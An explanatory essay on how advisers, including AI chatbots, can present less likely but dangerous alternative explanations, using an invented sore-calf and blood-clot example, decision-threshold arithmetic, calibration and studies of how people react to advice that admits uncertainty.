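# Presenting alternative hypotheses to users without seeming evasive or unhelpful

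## What the adviser has to convey, and when it sounds like evasion

People ask advisers what is wrong with a body, a machine or a plan, and the evidence they bring often fits more than one explanation. Besides the leading explanation, there are then one or more alternative hypotheses, which the evidence has not ruled out. Sometimes an alternative is unlikely but would do great harm if it were true and nobody acted on it. Leaving it out gives the person false certainty, but listing everything that could conceivably be wrong gives them little to act on and may seem like dodging the question. Psychologists, doctors and statisticians studied this problem long before chatbots existed, and it has become more pressing because so many people now take such questions to AI systems.

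### Four replies about a sore calf

Suppose a traveller wakes up with pain in one calf the morning after a long flight and asks an AI system what it is. On that description alone, assume the probabilities are 85% for a muscle strain, 10% for other harmless causes such as cramp, and 5% for a blood clot in a deep vein. These and all later figures about calves are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not medical estimates. The clot is the least likely cause but the most dangerous, because a piece can break off and lodge in the lungs, which can kill. Here are four replies the system might give.

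- The single answer: "You've strained your calf muscle. Rest it and the pain should go in a few days."
- The unranked list: "Calf pain after a flight can come from cramp, a bruise, a blood clot, a muscle strain, varicose veins or a trapped nerve."
- The disclaimer: "I'm an AI and can't diagnose medical conditions. Please consult a healthcare professional about any health concerns."
- The ranked answer: "This is most likely a muscle strain, which rest will settle. There is a small chance, perhaps one in twenty, of a blood clot, and that needs treatment quickly. Compare your calves: if the sore one is swollen, warm or red, see a doctor today. If you get chest pain or become short of breath, call an ambulance."

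The single answer gives the traveller a cause and something to do. Out of a hundred such travellers, 85 are told the right cause. Another 10 have a cramp and are told the wrong cause, but rest won't harm them. The remaining 5 have a clot and are told to wait.

The unranked list mentions the clot but leaves out the system's information about how likely each cause is. A reader who assumes the six causes are equally likely will put the chance of a clot at about 17%, more than three times too high. Another reader will notice that most of the causes are trivial and forget the rest, and neither reader will have learned what to do next.

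The traveller learns nothing about their calf from the disclaimer. Following it literally would mean seeing a doctor about every ache, and people who have read it many times will skip it.

The ranked answer takes longer to read and may frighten some people. It also doesn't name the other harmless causes or mention that a clot can be present in a calf that looks normal. But it puts the explanations in order, gives a rough size for the danger, and names a sign that would change the advice. Suppose that 7 in 10 clots come with swelling, but only 1 in 10 of the other complaints do. Among 1,000 travellers, 50 have clots and 35 of those have a swollen calf, as do 95 of the other 950. A swollen calf therefore raises the chance of a clot from 5% to 35 in 130, or about 27%. A calf of normal size lowers it to 15 in 870, just under 2%. "Is it swollen?" is a discriminating question, meaning that its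 answer shifts probability between the competing explanations. Whether a 5% chance is worth mentioning at all depends on how much worse a missed clot is than a needless visit to the doctor, which is known as the cost ratio.

### Hedges, disclaimers, refusals and evasion

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure". The ranked answer contains one, "most likely", which accurately lowers "this is a strain" from certainty to about 85%. "It might conceivably be a strain, though it's really hard to say" would be excessive hedging, because it expresses far more doubt than the evidence warrants.

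A disclaimer is a general warning that would fit any answer. One can test for it by moving it to another question. The sentence about consulting a healthcare professional would fit equally well under a question about a rash or a headache. Unlike a disclaimer, a real alternative hypothesis can turn out to be false. If the adviser says "You may have a blood clot", the traveller can look at the calf and learn something about whether that is true.

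An adviser who refuses declines the whole task, for example by saying "I can't answer questions about symptoms." Refusals are not always evasive. If the traveller asks what yesterday's scan showed without supplying the result, the adviser has no judgement to give, so declining is honest.

An evasive answer withholds a judgement that the adviser could have given. The unranked list is evasive by this definition, even though it contains no refusal and hardly any hedging, because the system had grounds for estimates of 85% and 5% and left them out. The same list would be a fair report from an adviser who could not rank the six causes. Evasion therefore depends on what the adviser knows as well as on the wording, so counting words like "possibly" is not enough to detect it.

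The traveller, like anyone reading a reply, cannot see the evidence behind it and has to judge by the wording. An honest account of doubt and an evasive one can then look rather alike, since both name more than one cause and use qualifying words. The ranked answer has features that an evasive one usually lacks, above all a commitment to one explanation and an instruction that depends on something the reader can check. It takes experiments to find out whether people notice those features and think better of the adviser for them.

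Actual replies tend to mix the types. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how language models handle triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care), includes ChatGPT-5.5's May 2026 reply to a user who said only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to sit or lie down and sip water. It then gave a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, followed by common causes from low blood sugar to medication effects. Only the last sentence asked whether the room was spinning, whether the user had eaten, and whether they could walk steadily. Hua and colleagues object that these questions were the right next step but came at the very end, where a dizzy person may struggle to pick them out. They do not dispute the medical content. Putting the emergency signs early is defensible, since a stroke leaves little time, and their own preferred reply keeps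 some brief precautions but drops the rest.

The pattern was common across the 11 models they tested. In cases where the correct step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies stuck to asking, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and a reply that gives several signals at once is hard to sort, so the exact figure may be somewhat off.

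### Doubt about the cause and doubt about chance

The traveller's calf either contains a clot or does not. The 5% reflects what the adviser does not know, and an ultrasound scan would push it close to 0% or 100%. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. If the scan finds a clot, asking the traveller more questions today won't settle whether a piece will break off during the coming week. The best a doctor can offer is a rate among similar patients. This is aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice.

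The boundary is not sharp, since a better understanding of clots would show that some of the apparent chance is ignorance, but it still matters for what the person should do. Doubt about the cause calls for a question, an examination or a test, whereas doubt about chance calls for treatment or a precaution, because further enquiry will not remove it. Someone who hears only "It's hard to be certain" cannot tell which kind of doubt is meant, or whether finding out more would help.

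Advice can also be sound for the question as asked but wrong once the user adds a detail. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, call the support for such advice conditional. They test for it by having a model choose between two options, then making the situation more specific and checking whether the choice changes. "Rest it" would be an example, because it is good advice on the bare description but bad advice for someone whose calf has swollen overnight. The ranked answer tells the traveller about that condition, which the single answer omits.

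### Calibration, and where a model's confidence comes from

An adviser is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often their claims prove right. Suppose an adviser tells each of a hundred travellers, "I'm 85% sure it's a strain." The adviser is calibrated if 85 of them turn out to have strains, overconfident if only 60 do, and underconfident if 97 do.

A calibrated number may still not be useful to any one traveller. The adviser who says 85% to everybody gives the people with clots the same figure as the people with strains. Another adviser, who asks more questions, might say 95% to 80 of the hundred and 45% to the other 20. This adviser is calibrated too if 76 of the 80 have strains and 9 of the 20 do, but now 11 of the 15 people without a strain are in the small group that got the low figure. Discrimination is the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones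 in this way, and an adviser can have calibration without discrimination or discrimination without calibration.

It isn't obvious what "85% sure" means when an AI system says it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a vast body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers then train it further, on example replies and on scores for its own replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. The model produces "probably" or "85%" in the same way as every other token, with no separate mechanism that measures its confidence and inserts the result. Training may have made these words track the chance of being right, or it may only have reproduced how sure people tend to sound when they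 write about sore legs, and the reader can't tell which from the words alone.

A model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the certainty it expresses in words or numbers. Researchers can measure something similar by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to "strain" and "clot" as next tokens, or by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers. These measures can disagree. In their review of earlier work, Vardi and Sedoc find that stated confidence can predict whether a factual answer is correct, and may be better calibrated than the token probabilities. They also find that models are often overconfident, and that the quality of stated confidence varies with the model, the task and the way of asking. A model may state high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when someone rewords the question.

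### Trust, reliance and the number of people asking

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, such as a traveller staying on the sofa because a chatbot recommended rest. People can trust a system that happens to agree with them, or depend on one they do not much trust. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is demanding because the user must tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. If all hundred travellers follow the single answer, 95 come to no harm, but none has told good advice from bad, and the reply gave them no way to do so.

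This matters because many people now ask chatbots for advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, February 2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, 24% use them daily, and a fifth ask them for medical advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, June 2026) found that a quarter of adults had used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which are roughly the traveller's two questions. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, puts the share who use AI for health information at least monthly at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. The practice extends beyond the US and beyond health. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% of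 whom had asked AI for advice.

What people do with the answers is harder to establish. Among Americans who had recently used AI for health information, Gallup found that 33% trusted it and 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. Skipping a visit would be the right decision for 95 of the hundred travellers, but a survey cannot identify the other five, and they may not be able to identify themselves. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly feel confident that they can tell true from false in it, compared with 51% of those who use it rarely or never, but the poll did not test whether they can.

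### What different kinds of evidence can show

An adviser who knows the probabilities and how bad each outcome would be can use decision theory to work out when to mention the clot. Decision theory doesn't cover how a frightened or hurried person will read the sentence. Risk communication researchers have studied part of this question by measuring what people understand by a word like "unlikely" and how they respond to small chances of serious harm. In experiments on human advisers, researchers vary how a person admits doubt and record what listeners think of the advice and whether they take it. The results may or may not carry over to software.

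Experiments on AI answers bear more directly on the traveller's case. Researchers can give people the same answer with and without expressed doubt, or several answers instead of one, to isolate the effect of presentation. They have mostly studied lay people. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what users did, and 20 of those recruited novices, so doctors, engineers and other expert users need to be studied separately. Interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance did not always do so. Seven of the studies reported an improvement, five reported harm, and six found no clear effect.

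A randomised trial can show whether people who consult an AI about their symptoms make better decisions than those who do not. In an audit, which is cheaper, researchers give a model prepared cases and grade its replies. This shows how often the model recommends the wrong level of care, but no patient has to interpret the answer or act on it. Other studies leave out the user entirely and compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Training experiments change the model, and can show whether a method that reduces false certainty teaches the model when it is likely to be wrong or only makes it hedge more often.

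## When an unlikely possibility deserves mention

### The threshold for acting

The traveller with the sore calf can see a doctor today or stay at home and rest. Let the loss from a needless visit be 1 unit, which covers the afternoon and perhaps a fee, and let the loss from a missed clot be R units, so that R is the ratio of the two losses. Let p be the probability of a clot.

Going costs 1 unit with probability 1 − p, which makes 1 − p on average. Staying costs R units with probability p, or pR on average. Going is better when pR is greater than 1 − p, and solving for p gives the action threshold:

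p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a missed clot is 5 times as bad as a needless visit (R = 5), the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. It falls to 1/11, or 9.1%, when R is 10, and to 1/51, or 2.0%, when R is 50. The traveller's 5% is too low to justify a visit when R is 10 but high enough when R is 50. Adding up the harm across a hundred such travellers gives the same answer. If they all see a doctor, the 95 needless visits do 95 units of harm. If they all stay at home, the 5 missed clots do 50 units of harm when R is 10 and 250 when R is 50. The two policies do equal harm when R is 19, so a visit is justified if a missed clot is more than 19 times as bad as a needless visit.

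The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This form makes clear that the harm of missing a danger includes only what acting would have prevented. A grave illness that nobody can treat has a small B, and may be less urgent than a milder one that a pill would cure. The harm of a miss is also an average. Some untreated clots never reach the lungs, so an adviser who assumes every missed clot is fatal will set R too high.

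How likely a possibility must be before it is worth acting on varies widely between decisions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy. Outside medicine, a programmer might be about to run a command that sometimes deletes a day's work, or 480 working minutes. If checking first takes one minute, the check is worth making whenever the chance of deletion is above about 0.2%.

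### Questions that move the probability across the threshold

A discriminating question helps because its answer can raise the probability above the threshold. An answer's strength is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the answer is among people with the danger than among people without it. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

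A 5% probability of a clot is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Suppose swelling in one leg is a weaker sign than the one in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the leg is swollen, the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Suppose the absence of swelling has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. If the leg isn't swollen, the odds become 0.4 to 19 instead, a probability of about 2%.

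For someone whose R is 10, the threshold of 9.1% lies between those results, so the state of the calf determines whether they should see a doctor. Someone whose R is 50 should see a doctor either way, because even with a normal calf the chance of a clot is 2.06%, just above their threshold of 1.96%. For them, asking about the calf doesn't help with the decision, even though the answer is highly informative about the cause.

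Real signs of a clot are weaker than these invented ones. *Measurement of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of non-invasive diagnostic testing strategies* (Goodacre, Sampson and colleagues, 2006) pooled studies of patients whom doctors already suspected of having a clot. Calf swelling had a likelihood ratio of 1.34, which would raise the traveller's probability from 5% to 6.6%, and its absence had a ratio of 0.66, which would lower it to 3.4%. The Wells score, which combines ten items, did much better. A high score had a ratio of 5.4, enough to raise 5% to 22%, and a low score had a ratio of 0.25, enough to lower it to 1.3%. Swelling may separate these patients less well than it would separate travellers in general, because it is one of the reasons doctors suspect a clot. Still, an adviser should be wary of relying on one sign alone. It also can't simply multiply the ratios for several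 signs, because signs such as swelling and a larger calf measurement tend to occur in the same people.

The Wells score also deducts two points when another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot, enough to cancel the points for a swollen calf and for tenderness along the deep veins.

In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added a second threshold to account for the option of investigating further. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a doctor does nothing when the probability is very low, treats when it is high, and investigates in between. The middle range is wider when the investigation is cheaper and safer. A question in a chat takes a few seconds, so it can be worth asking at probabilities too low to justify a scan.

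### Mentioning a danger without acting on it

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* proposes the broader term "decision threshold" to cover choices such as telling a patient about an untreatable disease or referring them elsewhere. Mentioning a danger is another such choice, and its threshold is usually lower than the one for acting.

The invented ratios of 4 and 0.4 would hold if two-thirds of people with clots and one-sixth of people without them had a swollen calf. Of 1,200 travellers, 60 would have clots, and 40 of those 60 would have a swollen calf, as would 190 of the 1,140 without clots. We can compare three policies with R set to 10.

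| What the adviser says | Missed clots | Needless visits | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about clots | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| "See a doctor today" | 0 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| "See a doctor today if the sore calf is swollen" | 20 | 190 | 390 |

Sending everyone to a doctor is the worst policy. The best is to mention the clot with a condition attached, which saves 210 units compared with silence, or 0.175 units per traveller. The sentence is therefore worth including if the time and worry it causes the average reader are less than about a sixth of the burden of a needless visit. If reading it were no burden, it would be worth including for any clot more likely than 2.4%. If the burden were a twentieth of that of a needless visit, the threshold would be 3.2%. Both are well below the 9.1% needed to justify acting.

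These savings depend on readers checking the calf and following the sentence's advice. If they all ignore it, they have spent time reading it for no benefit. If it frightens all 1,200 into seeing a doctor, the cost rises back to 1,140. By this reckoning, a mention is useful only when it changes what people do, watch for or ask next.

Users often need to know what to watch for as much as what to do. A strain should ease within days, so pain that is getting worse after a week is evidence against it. Doctors call advice about what to look out for and when to come back "safety-netting". If the advice doesn't include a time, the patient has to guess how long to wait. *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* found some safety-netting advice in 78% of 1,886 consultation records from Birmingham, but only one in five consultations included a time by which to return if symptoms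 persisted.

The effect of such advice on behaviour is less clear. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, combined studies comparing forms of advice to parents. Written advice lowered the odds of a return visit by about a quarter compared with usual care. Spoken, video and online advice may have increased parents' knowledge, while written advice may not have. Most of the evidence was of low certainty, and admitting doubt about the diagnosis was often only one of several components of the advice. Fewer return visits are also an improvement only if the seriously ill children still came back, which a total count cannot establish.

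### What a warning costs

A needless visit to a doctor can do more than waste an afternoon if it leads to tests. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, discuss testing for clots in the lungs. Emergency doctors often order a blood test and, if it is positive, a scan. Earlier researchers had used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate that patients with less than a 1.8% chance of a clot should not have even the blood test, because the harms of the scans that follow would outweigh the benefits. Newman and Schriger estimated what would happen if 10,000 patients who passed an eight-item safety checklist were tested anyway. Doctors would find 30 clots that they would otherwise have missed, but the tests and treatment would cause 73 serious adverse events, 36 of them fatal. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 14 to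 140 for the adverse events, but they show how testing for a rare condition can do more harm than the condition itself.

False alarms also lead to further investigations. According to *PrEdictive value of coMbined pre-test proBability and blOod gas anaLysis*, when patients have a low initial probability and a positive blood test, up to 95% of the scans find no clot. Scans can also turn up incidental findings such as nodules, which worry patients and can lead to more tests. *Application of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC rule) and age-adjusted D-Dimer* cites a figure of 24% for such findings. Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, describe interviews with 30 American clinicians, some of whom felt compelled to pursue findings they thought had little clinical importance. Counting all this as part of the harm of a false alarm makes R smaller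 and the threshold higher.

Warnings also use up people's attention. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes hospital teams deciding when a computer should alert them to a patient at risk. They weigh missed cases against the burden of alerts, and they consider options such as two or three alerts for each true case. If a danger has a 5% chance of applying to each reader, about twenty people read the warning for each one it applies to. A sentence in a chat interrupts less than a hospital alert, but someone who has read nineteen irrelevant warnings may well skip the next one.

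Mentioning remote dangers demands the most attention when there are many of them, as there are for almost any complaint. If calf pain had forty obscure causes, each with a probability of 0.1%, together they would come to 4%, nearly as much as the clot, so it would be wrong to ignore them all. But none would justify a visit by itself unless missing it were about a thousand times as bad as a needless trip, and listing all forty would make the clot easy to miss. The answer should instead group causes by what the person should do about them. "If the pain hasn't eased in a week, see a doctor" covers every cause that can wait a week, without naming any, but the clot needs its own sentence because it can't wait.

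### The ethics of causing worry

Doctors often leave out unlikely dangers to spare patients worry. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Cox, Hatfield and Fritz, 2024), 36 doctors given the same written cases differed markedly in which alternative diagnoses they discussed and whether they admitted doubt. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) argues that avoiding worry is not a good enough reason for silence.

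1. Something harms a person only if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it. This account of harm comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg.
2. Worry sometimes leaves people better off, because it prompts them to protect themselves, for example by returning when symptoms get worse. Such worry is not a harm.
3. Worry does harm people when it is out of proportion to the risk, when it stops them functioning, or when they can do nothing about its object.
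4. The duty to avoid harmful worry is not absolute. A doctor must weigh it against the patient's understanding, freedom to decide and trust, and against the harms of silence, which include patients imagining something worse or treating a provisional diagnosis as final.
5. Most patients appear to want to hear about diagnostic doubt even when it worries them.

Cox and Fritz conclude that doctors are often justified in disclosing doubt that causes worry, though not always.

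The first step is open to dispute. One might say that a frightened patient who gets treatment in time has been harmed but has benefited more, rather than not been harmed at all. This makes little difference, because under the fourth step even harmful worry is acceptable when enough good comes of it.

The second step, from worry to useful action, matters more, but the evidence for it is thin. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the British public two videos of a doctor explaining the same case, with much more doubt expressed in one than in the other. The more doubtful version raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale, but raised people's stated likelihood of seeking further care by only 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. Most participants already said they would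 be very likely to return, so the scale left little room for an increase, and what people say after a video may differ from what they do when ill. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that worry prompts useful action, but does not refute it.

The fifth step has better support. An estimated 64% preferred the version that expressed more doubt, including some who said it worried them more. Many wanted to understand the situation and did not connect this with any decision. The ethical argument differs here from the arithmetic above, which gives no value to information that doesn't change a decision. If people value understanding for its own sake, an adviser has a reason to explain more than the threshold requires, at least to those who want it.

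Cox and Fritz argue that weighing the consequences of a disclosure is worthwhile even though nobody can foresee them all. A doctor can only go by reasonable expectations, as with a drug that cures 99% of patients and badly harms 1%. This is convincing, since silence has unforeseeable consequences too. A harder objection to answer is that patients differ and doctors cannot tell who wants what. In the video study, neither education nor a questionnaire about tolerance of uncertainty predicted people's preferences. Asking patients what they want to know has a limit, because they cannot request information about a danger they have never heard of. The approach is also open to a charge of paternalism, because a doctor who calculates whether worry will be good for a patient is already deciding on the patient's behalf. Cox and Fritz recommend that doctors examine their own assumptions, which reduces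 the problem but does not remove it.

Cox and colleagues infer from the majority preference that doctors should lean towards disclosure when they don't know what a patient wants. That is a reasonable default, but it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If the minority found the extra detail very distressing and the majority found it only mildly interesting, saying less could be better overall. In a conversation, an adviser can partly avoid this dilemma by immediately mentioning any danger that calls for its own action and offering to go through the other possibilities.

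### Whose costs count

The formula needs a value for R, and people with the same illness can reasonably disagree about it. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients who have had one clot and might take a drug to prevent another. In the trial data, the drug prevents about 81% of recurrences but adds 4.8 percentage points to the risk of bleeding. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when 0.81 times the risk of recurrence exceeds 4.8%, which means a risk above 5.9%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding. Two patients with a 3% risk of recurrence could therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

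The answer also changes when costs to other people are counted. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, estimated the risk of a clot at which hospital inpatients should receive preventive injections. When they counted only the patient's health, the threshold was 0.3%, which every patient in their sample met. It rose to 1.0% when they also counted money, valuing each additional year of healthy life at $100,000. The median doctor in a survey of 214 called a 5% risk high, but hospital records showed that doctors treated half of patients whose predicted risk was only 1.25%. Asking people for their threshold may therefore give a different answer from watching what they do. Researchers can also infer from an adviser's choices how the adviser weighs one kind of error against the other, and have done so for language models.

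A warning that mainly protects the adviser should not count as a benefit to the person reading it. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* links some American testing to legal pressure, including tests on patients whose doctors are convinced they have no clot. An AI company could be similarly tempted to warn too often, because a missed clot may bring a lawsuit while users and clinics bear the burden of a thousand needless visits.

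### When the probabilities are unreliable

The formula also needs a value for p, and the same evidence can imply different values in different groups of people. Freund and colleagues report that among low-risk American patients who passed the eight-item checklist, 1.4% had a clot in the lung, which is below the 1.8% threshold for testing. The figures were 5.4% and 6.7% in two European studies. Freund and colleagues suspect that much of the gap arose because those studies included patients at higher initial risk, and two later European studies of low-risk patients found rates of zero and 0.5%. Chatbot users are another group, and an adviser may have no good figures for how often users who type in a given complaint have a given disease.

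Uncertainty about a probability does not always change the decision. Suppose the traveller's 5% is the average of two equally likely values for the true figure, 1% and 9%. If the traveller must choose without learning more, only the average matters. With an R of 15, the threshold is 6.25%, so the traveller should stay at home. But a question that could reveal the true figure becomes valuable, because at 9% the traveller should go.

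An estimate that is consistently wrong is more dangerous. If a system gives a 5% estimate in cases where 12% of people have clots, a traveller with an R of 10 will stay at home when they should see a doctor. The adviser can check how large an error would reverse the advice. With an R of 50, "see a doctor" is right for any probability above 2%, so it would still be right if the true figure were half the 5% estimate. With an R of 10, "stay at home" becomes wrong once the true figure passes 9.1%, which is less than double the estimate, so the adviser has good reason to add a sign to watch for.

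A more cautious adviser might use the highest plausible probability instead of the best estimate. This protects people if the adviser underestimates a danger, but it makes the list of possibilities long again, because the probabilities of obscure causes are uncertain and many could be higher than they seem. The rule is easier to defend for dangers like the clot, where the person can do something specific and easy, such as comparing their two calves.

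## Experiments on human advisers who admit uncertainty

The comparison of three policies for 1,200 travellers assumed that they all took the adviser seriously, but some may not if the adviser admits doubt. Suppose half the readers of the conditional warning decide that the adviser doesn't know much, and stay at home whatever their calf looks like. The total loss with the warning is then 495 units instead of 390. That is still better than the 600 units for silence, but half the benefit is gone. The damage would be greater if those readers also ignored the adviser's later advice, or turned to someone who sounded surer. Psychologists have tested whether people react this way, mostly with forecasts of sports matches, and medical researchers have tested it with invented consultations.

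### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated how confident an adviser sounds from how certain the advice is. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" sounds hesitant but makes a definite forecast, while "The home team has a 60% chance of winning" is an uncertain forecast stated confidently.

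Across 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event, such as the result of a match, after receiving advice. Participants rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between two advisers in the other two. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got lower ratings than confident ones. Advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another, did not get lower ratings. In the choice studies, participants were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from sounding confident but not from claiming false certainty.

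The one exception was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably", according to *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the research by the business school Chicago Booth. This is puzzling, because "will probably win" and "is more likely to win" convey much the same information. Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a firm claim about the odds, while "probably" sounds as if the adviser is backing away from a firm claim about the result. If so, small differences in wording matter, and a phrase's meaning alone isn't enough to predict how people will react to it.

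### Following advice that comes with a range

Gaertig and Simmons measured whether people act on advice, rather than how they rate their trust in it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in an American football game, saw an adviser's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit for a small cash prize. Some saw only the adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true figure. For example, the adviser might give a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies and a person in the other two.

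The range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven, and it averaged about three percentage points in the sports studies. The table shows how often participants chose the adviser's guess over their own in four of the studies: the largest, the only one where the effect was negative, and the two with human advisers.

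| What people predicted | Adviser | Participants | Best guess only | Best guess and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games | Statistical model | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Hits in baseball games | Statistical model | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in baseball games | Person (random advice) | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Strangers' answers to a survey | Person | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% to 40.8% |

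Three points is small compared with how often people reject good advice. The statistical models predicted better than the participants in every study that used good advice, yet in most of those studies people kept their own guess at least 60% of the time.

In the study in the table's third row, the "advice" was a random number between 13 and 26, and the participants' own guesses were closer to the truth. Adding a range still made them more likely to follow the advice. In another baseball study, people who received good advice followed it more often than people who received random advice, by about eight points, but Gaertig and Simmons found no sign that the effect of the range depended on the quality of the advice. A range therefore makes an adviser more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. An adviser could exploit this by attaching an invented range to a worthless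 estimate.

In the survey study, people followed advice with a 75% range about as often as advice with a wider 95% range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people care more about seeing that an adviser has considered uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is. That would help an adviser's reputation, but it also suggests that some readers may not use the numbers.

Some readers did use the ranges to check their own guesses. In the survey study, showing the 95% range raised the share who took the advice from 36% to 46% among people whose own prediction fell outside it. Among people whose prediction fell inside it, the share dropped from 32% to 28%, which could be due to chance. In nearly all the other studies, the range also had a larger effect on people whose guess fell outside it, though in most of them it slightly raised reliance among the rest too. People can use a range to judge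 whether their own view is plausible, which they can't do with a single best guess. A ranked list of diagnoses could similarly help a traveller who is convinced that the pain is a trapped nerve, by showing how far down the list that explanation comes, even though diagnoses don't lie along a scale as scores do.

Gaertig and Simmons caution that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may want an expert to add a clear recommendation to the forecast.

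### Doctors who are not sure

*Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical experiment closest to the sports studies. The researchers asked 71 American parents to read one of three versions of a story about a child with stomach pain and inconclusive test results. The doctor was "not sure" which disease it was in the first version, listed several possible diseases in the second, and named the most likely one in the third. The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure* reports that all three versions ended with the doctor comforting the parent and setting out a plan of visits and tests for the next fortnight.

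Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to follow the instructions. The other two versions got similar ratings. This agrees with the sports studies and shows that a plan and some kindness do not fully make up for a blunt "not sure".

The sample was very small, however, with 71 parents (89% of them women) split into three groups of about 24. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. The drop for "not sure" may be real, but its size is very uncertain. Concluding that parents do not care whether a doctor ranks the diagnoses or merely lists them would be even riskier, since the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. Real indifference would not be reassuring either, because a doctor who could have ranked the diagnoses but evasively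 listed them instead would lose nothing by it.

A doctor who names diseases also gives the parents some evidence of medical thinking, which a doctor who says only "I'm not sure which disease this is" does not. The lower ratings may therefore reflect the missing content as well as the admitted doubt.

The video study of 111 people by Cox and colleagues found that expressed doubt raised worry, but its result for trust was different. Participants watched two versions of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit, in random order. In one version the doctor expressed doubt in several ways, some explicit and some implicit, and in the other the doctor acknowledged none.

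Seventy-one people preferred the version with more doubt and 40 preferred the one with less, so the earlier estimate of 64% has a plausible range of 55% to 73%.

Trust hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, it was 0.17 points higher for the more doubtful doctor, with a plausible range from 0.30 lower to 0.65 higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the range makes a large loss of trust unlikely. The doubtful doctor also scored 0.35 points higher for competence, which could also be chance.

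Worry was the only rating that clearly changed, with the rise of just over one point already described.

People rated their own understanding, but 76% of the answers were 9 or 10, which left almost no room for a difference and made comparison impossible. Nobody tested whether people could say what the doctor thought was wrong, or how likely it was.

Admitting doubt did no visible harm here, although it had harmed the doctor in the stomach pain study. The difference may be due to chance, given the size of that study. Another possible explanation is that the doctor in the videos gave reasons for the doubt, by discussing other illnesses and what the tests could not rule out. The most common reason people gave for preferring this version was that they wanted to be better informed. The video study cannot show whether people liked the candour or the detail, because no participant saw a doctor who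 gave the detail but hid the doubt.

Participants also saw both doctors, which patients almost never do. After watching the fuller explanation, they could tell what the other doctor had left out. Patients who hear only the confident explanation may be content with it.

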